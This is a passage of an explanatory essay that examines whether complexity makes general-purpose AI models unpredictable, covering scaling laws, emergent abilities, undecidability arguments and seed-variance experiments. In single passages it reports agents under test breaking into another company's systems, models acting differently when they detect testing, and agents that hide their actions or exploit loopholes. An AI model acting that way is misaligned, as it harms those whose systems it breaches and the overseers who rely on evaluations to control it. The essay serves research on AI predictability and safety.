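# Whether growing complexity makes general-purpose AI models unpredictable, and what safety mechanisms that would require

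## The argument that complexity makes AI models unpredictable

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text and code, answering questions, producing images and operating a computer. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the best known. Many researchers and official bodies argue that as these models grow more complex, their makers understand them less and can predict them less well. They conclude that people need safeguards that work even when nobody can foresee what a model will do. This argument combines several separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

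### How developers make a general-purpose model

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, and when it misbehaves they can usually find the instruction at fault. A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a result. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter, or weight. Current models have billions or trillions of parameters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

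Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model receives passages of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its error on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text. An algorithm then calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

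In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the parameters further using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, rather than from size alone. The number of parameters is still the usual measure of a model's size, but it no longer captures everything that makes one model more complex than another.

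Developers choose the data, the training objective and the shape of the network, and the model's behaviour comes out of the training. Nobody writes down how the model should add two numbers or when it should refuse a request. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), for *Behind the Curtain*, that developers cannot design specific behaviours as they can with traditional software: "you're sort of growing it." The training objective also only partly matches the developers' intentions. A company wants accurate and helpful answers, but the objective is a low error at guessing the next word.

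An agent is a model that uses tools to take a series of actions with little human direction between steps. Developers connect the model to a web browser, a memory store or a computer, and add software that returns the result of each action to the model so it can choose the next one. This matters for safety because a person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent may act on a mistake, such as by deleting a file, before anyone can catch it.

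### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. General-purpose models are growing more complex.
2. The more complex a model is, the less its makers understand it.
3. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a system that nobody understands.
4. Unpredictable systems with wide powers can do grave harm.
5. Such systems therefore need safeguards that work without prediction.

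This is a reconstruction. Most people who use the argument assert two or three of the premises and leave the others implied.

Most engineering safeguards depend on predicting how a system will fail. A safeguard that works without prediction has to hold whatever the model does. For example, an agent with no network connection cannot send data to an outsider, whether or not anyone expected it to try, provided that it is really disconnected.

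AI agents have made Premise 4 more pressing. In *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, a policy brief for the European branch of a computing society, Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) warn that agents can "evolve unpredictably", interact with one another and operate beyond meaningful human control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also stated the premise in a January 2026 essay. According to Semafor's summary, he argued that disaster is plausible but not inevitable, because AI is unpredictable.

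### Who has made the argument, and in what form

The most careful early version of this argument, by researchers at Anthropic, is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). It describes the paradox that large models' overall performance is highly predictable, but their specific abilities, the inputs they will receive and the outputs they will produce are not.

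A model's loss is the predictable part. A formula called the scaling law relates it to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. The formula is a power law, which for model size *N* has the form *L* = *aN*^(−*b*), where researchers fit *a* and *b* to the results of earlier training runs. Each doubling of *N* multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−*b*), as long as data and computing power do not run short. On logarithmic axes the results fall on a straight line, with only tiny deviations across several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

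Performance on some specific tasks rose sharply as models grew. Versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was correct 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day. Similarly, a smooth average over all text can hide sharp changes on one small task.

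General-purpose models can also surprise people without any sudden jump in ability. They accept any input, so some of their abilities stay unknown until someone happens to ask. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The paper concludes that larger models tend to be "harder to characterize than smaller ones".

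This supports the argument less well than people who later used it suggest. Researchers forecast loss very closely for models whose inner workings they did not understand, so premise 3 is false if it covers every kind of prediction. Ganguli and colleagues say larger models are hard to characterise mostly because there are too many inputs and subjects to try, but a model could have that breadth and still have quite simple internal workings. The examples also come from models that were surpassed long ago, and they show that abrupt changes can happen but not how common they are.

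A year later the argument reached the general public, in a much blunter form. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, early signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari. They described AI systems as digital minds that no one, including their creators, "can understand, predict, or reliably control", and they wanted to step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". (Emergent abilities are those absent in smaller models that appear abruptly in larger ones.)

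The letter's signatories listed understanding, prediction and control side by side, as if losing one meant losing all three, and did not explain how they relate. Their remedy also differs from step 5. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", and that confidence would require more prediction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the fullest official statement of the argument. Bengio and colleagues name three technical obstacles to managing risk: new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, a problem they call the evaluation gap. On premise 2, they explain that training spreads information across a very large number of parameters, so researchers have difficulty isolating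 the part responsible for a given behaviour and often cannot trace how an input led to an output. As a result, nobody can yet give a robust figure for the reliability of a general-purpose model, although mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical standard.

Bengio and colleagues also describe the usual response, defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that one failure does not cause harm. They make no policy recommendations, so their version of step 5 is closer to a description of what organisations do than to a demand. They attribute some failures of prediction to causes other than complexity. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, and the models have too many uses for anyone to test them all. They also judge that general-purpose systems are on the whole becoming more reliable and secure, which fits poorly with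 the claim that unpredictability is steadily growing.

In September 2026 the argument became front-page news. That July, agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and leaders of AI companies now spoke more openly about what they did not know. VandeHei and Allen wrote that AI developers admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) quotes Amodei's acknowledgment that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from the same month, Amodei (2026) warned that AI's growing role in building its own successors could outpace the human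 ability to understand and control them.

Researchers inside the companies also sounded worried. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger had also written that auditing models for hidden faults was "starting to get really hard".

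These people have better access to the models than anyone else, and their admissions don't obviously benefit their companies. But their statements are loose evidence for the argument because they address different subjects. Altman was talking about AI's consequences for the world, Amodei about mechanisms inside a model, and Hubinger about the difficulty of an audit. A person could understand any one of these well and the others badly.

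On 21 September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, presented this as a problem of systems that are "increasingly difficult to predict". The Panel's press release instead emphasises agents that are harder to monitor, better at finding loopholes and able to hide what they do. Rudaw reported that the Panel had written in July that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". A system without such a guarantee may still be fairly predictable, because it may follow its instructions on nearly every occasion even if no one can prove that it always will.

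Some of these statements also share contributors, so they are not all independent judgements. Bengio signed the 2023 letter, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and Amodei co-wrote the 2022 paper.

### Where people disagree

Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because there are other ways to respond to an unpredictable system. One is to withhold the wide powers. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and favors agents over which people keep some control. Another is to go more slowly, which Amodei and Altman both supported in September 2026, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman also said, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety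 concerns* (2026), that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Such a case normally includes some forecast of what the model will do.

The principles for agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) are closer to step 5. They include least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires), interruptibility (people can stop the agent) and runtime assurance (a simple, checked component monitors a complex one and takes over before the complex one breaks a limit).

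Other critics dispute the premises. Some hold that larger models are more regular. They can cite Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which says AI systems get "predictably better" at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as computing power and training grow. Rylan Schaeffer, then a Stanford graduate student in computer science, argued in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that the apparent surprises are artefacts of how researchers score the models. Still others locate the danger in a model's goals. Bengio, on behalf of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, listed the conditions for loss of control as a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and did not include complexity.

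Each step of the argument needs different evidence. Counts of parameters, data and computing power can show that models are growing more complex (premise 1), but only in ways that can be counted. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, can help show whether makers understand complex models less (premise 2). That premise would be false if researchers could explain a large model's answers as fully as a small one's.

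Whether a lack of understanding prevents prediction (premise 3) can be tested by comparing forecasts with results. These forecasts can cover which abilities a larger model will have, where and how consistently it will err, and whether it will behave in use as it did in tests. Every accurate forecast about a model that nobody can explain counts against the premise, while a failed forecast supports it only weakly, since something other than complexity may have caused the failure. Studies of agents in groups and of real incidents bear on the danger of unpredictable systems with wide powers (premise 4), but only where surprise caused the damage, rather than careless security or a known fault. The evidence relevant to the conclusion comes from trials of the safeguards themselves, especially cases where a model did something their designers had not anticipated.

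## Complexity, understanding and predictability told apart

Premise 1 is that general-purpose models are growing more complex. There are at least four kinds of complexity, and one can increase without the others.

Developers can give a model more parameters, which leaves more numbers for researchers to interpret. They can add stages of training, so that the finished model depends on several sets of data and rewards. They can let the model reason for longer. A model with fixed parameters may write ten tokens or ten thousand before it answers, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early mistake can carry through to the answer. Developers can also connect the model to tools, memory and other agents, so its behaviour depends on web pages and files they have never seen.

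How complex a system looks also depends on who is looking. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, describe a tool at Morgan Stanley that gives an adviser a meeting summary and a draft email about forty seconds after a conversation with a client. The adviser sees one browser page, but the tool relies on data pipelines, risk procedures and a group of specialists who oversee them. Hasan and colleagues argue that a simple interface moves complexity from the user to the organisation rather than removing it.

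### Capability can rise without a larger training run

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that models can become more capable without getting bigger. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published its models' pre-training losses in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Kaplan wrote that capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, the threshold at which laws in California and New York start to treat a model as a frontier model.

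Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's capability without changing its pre-training loss, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins. The figures below come from 机器之心's report. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
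| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses are comparable only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scores well above GPT-4.5 even though o3 has a worse loss. The three versions of Claude Sonnet have the same loss, which suggests that their gains came mostly from later training.

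These figures count operations, not parameters. Training operations grow roughly with parameters multiplied by training tokens, so a developer could train a larger model on less text for the same total. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. Algorithms and scale are also not independent causes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements have little effect or even do harm in small training runs and help more as runs grow.

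Premise 1 is therefore better supported for stages of training than for size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. The timing fits Kaplan's account, but it does not prove that these changes caused the speedup.

Different kinds of complexity may have opposite effects on conduct. Anthropic put four models of increasing size and strength through the same round of post-training, then audited them for misaligned behaviour. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan worries instead about heavy reinforcement learning, which can amplify any flaw in how developers set the rewards, and Anthropic uses thousands of separate training environments.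 The audit is preliminary evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its better score. Misaligned behaviour is also not the same as unpredictable behaviour, but the result still makes it hard to treat complexity as one quantity with one effect.

### Four things to predict

"Predictable" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model sits an exam of 1,000 questions and has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right. Its average performance is easy to forecast, because it will get about 700 right and rarely miss that number by more than 30. Single answers are much harder to forecast, because nobody can predict with more than 70% accuracy whether a given answer will be right. Two attempts at the same question are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so they get the same result only 58% of the time.

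Now suppose that another model always gets the same 700 questions right and the same 300 wrong. Anyone who has graded it once can predict its result on every question when it takes the test again. But its average score is the same as the first model's, so a forecaster who knew only the average could not tell the two models apart.

Neither model's exam results would show what it would do with access to a company's email account. Behavior in new situations is the hardest of the four things to predict, because the forecaster has no record of similar cases. It is also what people usually mean when they worry about unpredictable AI.

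### Gases, pendulums and simple rules

Some physical systems are predictable as a whole even though they are complex and nobody understands what each part is doing. *Prediction* (2010) puts the number of air molecules in an office at about 10^25, each on a chaotic path that nobody can forecast beyond a few collisions. Yet the gas as a whole closely follows a simple law, *PV* = *NkT*, where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *k* a constant and *T* the absolute temperature. If someone heats a sealed tank from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by 10%. The huge number of molecules makes the gas more predictable, because random fluctuations in an average over *N* independent parts shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*. For 10^25 molecules, that is about 3 parts in 10 trillion.

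Robert Boyle published the relation between a gas's pressure and volume in 1662, about two centuries before physicists had a developed theory of molecules. People could therefore predict how gases behave long before they understood why, much as developers can now forecast a model's loss. Gases show that a system with many parts can be predictable, but not that a neural network is. Gas molecules are interchangeable, whereas training gives a model's parameters different roles, and changing a few of them may matter a great deal.

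A double pendulum is the opposite case. It is a swinging rod with a second rod hanging from its end, and Newton's laws describe its motion completely. When it swings widely, a small error *ε* in measuring its starting position grows roughly as *εe*^(*λt*), where *t* is time and *λ* is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error is as large as the swing itself, *Δ*, at about *t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*ε*). Because of the logarithm, measuring more precisely extends the forecast very little. If *λ* is 5 per second, a measurement a thousand times more precise adds only 1.4 seconds. Understanding a mechanism is therefore not enough to predict its behavior for long, and the same might be true of a neural network that researchers had fully explained.

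Cellular automata show that knowing a system's exact rules and starting state may not give a shortcut to predicting its later states. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules produce patterns that look random. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that most of these are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to compute all million steps.

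Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether complex systems become easier to predict when people need less detail. They grouped neighbouring cells of cellular automata into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a rule that determines the blocks' next values from their current values alone. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary automata. Rule 146, for example, looks random cell by cell. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which any solid stretch of 1s shrinks from its edges and disappears.

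The result for the 240 rules is weaker than it sounds, because some of the block rules are as complicated as the originals. Rule 110 is the only elementary automaton proved irreducible, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's predictable description of it is trivial: the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. Rule 30 was among the 16 they could not simplify, and they did not know whether this was because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason. Coarse predictions of an irreducible system are therefore possible, but they may not be the predictions people want.

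### Yampolskiy's argument and the chess program

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove that people cannot predict a sufficiently capable AI system. He defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take, even when its final goals are known. His proof is by contradiction. A superintelligence is defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

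Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at its level by making those moves. Its developers could not play that well, so they could not have foreseen its every move, but they could predict that it would try to win.

That prediction is also the main objection to the argument. Yampolskiy quotes it from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described a balance between "the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". As a program gets stronger, an observer may become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Because Yampolskiy's definition covers only specific actions, the objection does not refute the conclusion, but it greatly reduces what follows from it.

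How reassuring the objection is depends on two features of chess. First, Deep Blue's goal was known because its programmers wrote it. The forecast "It will get what it is aiming at" is useful only to someone who knows the aim, and the developers of a general-purpose model do not write its aims down. Second, only the result of a chess game matters, and the rules limit how a player can reach it. Outside a game, how an agent reaches its goal matters too. Yampolskiy argues that countless paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have harmful side effects. A person might correctly predict that an agent will finish a task and still fail to foresee the harm it will cause along the way.

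The proof has a gap as well, because it treats prediction as something a person does by unaided thought. Someone with a copy of the system could run the copy and see its decisions without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

Yampolskiy's proof is about ability, not complexity, so it doesn't support the claim that complexity makes models unpredictable. A programmer can write a fairly short chess program, understand every line of it and still lose to it.

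### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

Some writers appeal to a more rigorous result, Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints a harmful instruction. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether that program has it.

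The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier discovery that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector of harmful programs. For any program *M*, we could write a new program that runs *M* with its output hidden and then, if *M* stops, prints a harmful instruction. The new program is harmful exactly when *M* stops, so the detector would reveal whether *M* stops, for every *M*, which Turing proved impossible.

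*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every function. It may still be possible to decide whether a particular function has the property. The theorem applies equally to ordinary software and neural networks, and engineers do prove useful facts about particular programs. The theorem does not imply that a larger network is harder to predict than a smaller one.

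For a single ordinary neural network, however, the question is decidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that such a network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle someone could try them all and check each output, although the work would be far beyond any computer.

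A model that always finishes an answer may never finish a task when it runs as an agent, because the software may keep calling it until its output marks the task as complete. Melo and colleagues propose a fixed limit on the number of steps, which guarantees that the whole system stops.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness helps less than this suggests. Exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite system has a given property, but no algorithm can certify that property across all finite systems, and an AI that rewrites its own code might turn into any of them. This is a real problem for systems that modify themselves without restriction. It is less of a problem for a model whose parameters stay fixed during use, though its developers would have to check each new version from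 scratch.

### Too many inputs to check

A finite problem can still be too large to compute. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. In principle, a computer could work backwards from the final positions and find the best move in every position, but no computer could get through them all.

A language model has far more possible inputs. Suppose it recognises 100,000 different tokens and receives an input of 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of text. Each position can hold any of the 10^5 tokens, so there are (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5000 possible inputs. Testing a billion billion inputs every second since the universe began would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

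Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and inputs of at most three tokens. It had only 14 possible inputs, so they tried them all and tabulated the probabilities of what comes next. Anyone with the full table can predict the model as well as its randomness allows, without understanding how it works. The same table for GPT-3 would have about 10^9632 nonzero entries, far more than the roughly 5 × 10^11 tokens in the model's training text.

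Most of those inputs are gibberish, and leaving them out makes the table smaller. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible texts of *K* tokens as roughly *Tb*^(*K*−1), where *T* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *b* is the far smaller number that could sensibly come next. If *b* were only 10, the 1,000-token example would still have about 10^1004 plausible inputs. A safety check must also cover the gibberish, since an attacker can type it on purpose.

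### Whether a network can be predicted only by running it

Engineers rarely test a system on every possible input. They trust a pocket calculator to multiply numbers nobody has tried on it, for example, because they have a theory of how it multiplies. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that no such theory is possible for neural networks, and that this makes them inherently unreliable.

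Worden imagines a multiplication program that consists of an enormous table of stored answers of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests. Because no rule connects the entries, Worden says, the tests show only that those 120 are right. A neural network is in the same position, because the only full theory of it is a list of billions of connection strengths. The only way to predict an output from that list is to do the arithmetic, which amounts to running the network. Any small change to the input might completely change the output, so passing tests gives no grounds for confidence about untested inputs.

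This goes too far, though it would be the strongest support for premise 3 if it were right. The 120 tests are evidence about the untested entries, provided that the tester chose them at random. If a fraction *r* of the table were wrong, the chance of 120 correct answers in a row would be (1 − *r*)^120, which falls below 5% once *r* is more than about 2.5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that at least 97% of the table is right, without knowing anything about where it came from. Worden is correct that no number of such tests could show the table to be perfect, but people often need to know only that the error rate is low.

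Developers can also sometimes predict a model's output by running the model. They can copy it exactly, which is impossible with the weather, and see how the copy responds to a proposed input. With random sampling, the original may answer differently, so they may need to run the copy many times to learn the range of answers. This works less well for an agent, because the copy would also need the same websites, files and people to respond to it.

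The main reply to Worden is that aggregate regularities may suffice even when nobody can derive any individual output. Scaling laws for loss are one example. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports another across thousands of publicly released models. For each task, the best performance that developers could reliably reach with a given amount of training computation followed a simple S-shaped curve, which stayed stable over time for most tasks but not for mathematical reasoning. Individual models were much less regular because later stages of training varied so much that two teams with the same budget could produce models with very different capabilities.

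Whether an aggregate error rate is enough depends on the use. A company that wants a model to sort customer complaints can plan around a known error rate. For an agent that controls something dangerous, one failure may be too many, and even if its operators knew reliably that it failed once in a million actions, they would not know which action to stop. The rate would also hold only while the agent's work resembled the cases used to estimate it.

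## Predicting which abilities a larger model will have

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss much better than its abilities, and researchers have argued since 2022 about why. Their answers matter for premise 3 because unexpected abilities are the standard example of unpredictability in models.

### What the scaling law forecasts

In the simple power law for loss, *L*(*N*) ∝ *N*^(−*α*), every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by the same factor, which is about 0.83 if *α* is 0.08. This cannot go on forever, because the loss would approach zero and nobody can guess every next word of a text. The most widely used formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Small-Scale Experiments*, therefore includes a floor and also takes account of the training data. In slightly different letters, it is:

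*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers fit the other constants. Since the computing power *C* grows roughly with *N* × *D*, developers have to split a fixed amount of it between the two. At the best split, making the model slightly larger would lower the loss exactly as much as the resulting cut in training text would raise it. If developers always use the best split, *N* grows as *C*^(*β*/(*α*+*β*)) and the loss above *E* shrinks as *C*^(−*αβ*/(*α*+*β*)). If *α* and *β* were both 0.3, ten times the computing power would remove about 29% of the loss above *E*.

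The best-known studies disagreed about how to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Loss fell smoothly in both studies, but the earlier one had led developers to train overly large models on too little text.

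Even a perfect forecast of loss would also not be enough to predict most abilities, because loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose the answers to addition problems make up one in 100,000 tokens. If a model improved from hopeless guesses on those tokens, with a loss of 5 on each, to complete certainty in the correct answers, with a loss of 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.00005. A developer who watched only the average would not notice that the model had learned to add.

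### Abrupt abilities and the choice of measure

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that nobody could have extrapolated from smaller models, which is now the usual definition. As Hong and Hong (2025) recount in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wei's group plotted accuracy against size for several model families, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. On arithmetic, translation and some reasoning tasks, the curves stayed flat and then rose steeply, and the group left the cause open.

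A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Stanford HAI reported that 25 of the 29 metrics they examined showed steady improvement with model size. The other four were all-or-nothing measures such as exact string match, which gives no credit to a sum with a single wrong digit. They also produced an apparent jump in computer vision, where nobody had reported emergent abilities, by applying a harsh metric to a vision model.

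This objection rests on simple arithmetic. If a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^10.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 points to the score on whole answers, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 55. A researcher who plotted only whole-answer scores would therefore see an ability appear suddenly, but could have anticipated it by plotting the accuracy per token.

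This explains the shape of the curve, but it makes forecasting only somewhat easier. People usually need the whole answer to be correct. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit out of ten in the account number goes to the wrong account. Calculating the chance of a fully correct answer from the accuracy per token, *p*, also magnifies any error in *p*. For ten tokens, a 1% error in *p* becomes an error of about 10% in the result. For a hundred tokens, the model succeeds less than 1% of the time if *p* is 0.95, but 37% of the time if *p* is 0.99.

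Schaeffer concluded that if human-level general AI arrives, "we should be able to see it coming". That goes further than the evidence. Drawing a smooth curve for a known task after the larger models exist does not show that researchers can forecast an ability nobody has thought to measure. The scoring also did not account for every jump. By Schaeffer's own count, 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed abrupt.

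### Training the same model hundreds of times

Researchers on both sides usually examined only one training run per model size. Each run starts from a random seed, which determines the initial values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to see how much the results depended on the seed.

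The researchers trained some models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. They trained others to count in sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds at each size. They trained every model until it stopped improving on its training lengths, so the tests measured whether it had learned a method that carried over to longer problems.

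At many sizes, the addition models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. A researcher who followed a single seed from size to size might see a smooth curve, or a sudden jump where one model landed in the failing group and the next size up landed in the successful one. The same seed gives unrelated starting values in a larger network, so each point on the curve is a separate random draw.

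Suppose the chance of success at three increasing model sizes is 20%, 50% and 80%, and a laboratory trains one model at each size. It has a 32% chance of seeing only the largest model succeed, and would then probably conclude that the ability emerges at that size. A second laboratory using the same method also has a 32% chance of seeing only the smallest model fail, and would then conclude that the ability emerges at the middle size.

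In the real experiments, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. But the share of models that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models. The main exception was among the smallest networks, where highly successful runs appeared suddenly once a network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens). Zhao and colleagues treat this as the minimum capacity the task requires. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

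They also tested the mirage objection directly. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged these losses over all the problems. This measure has no pass/fail threshold and changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. The models still fell into two groups, so harsh scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximation. In models from Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5 family, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using 80 different sets of random numbers for each mixture.

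When exam questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or higher. Models with 1.5 billion parameters already reached that level consistently at 10%.

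The split in the smaller models remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the exam instead of accuracy. But the models' ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so a forecaster could have predicted it closely without knowing which models would be able to take the exam. The ability was modest, since the successful models had learned the answer format and recovered only some of their knowledge.

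In another experiment, larger models were harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, a network would score 100% if it always used the correct rule and 0% if it always used the cruder one. Three-layer networks scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Someone who had seen only the smaller networks would not have expected either result. Yet once trained, each six-layer network tended to apply its rule more consistently than the smaller networks did.

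### What changes inside the network

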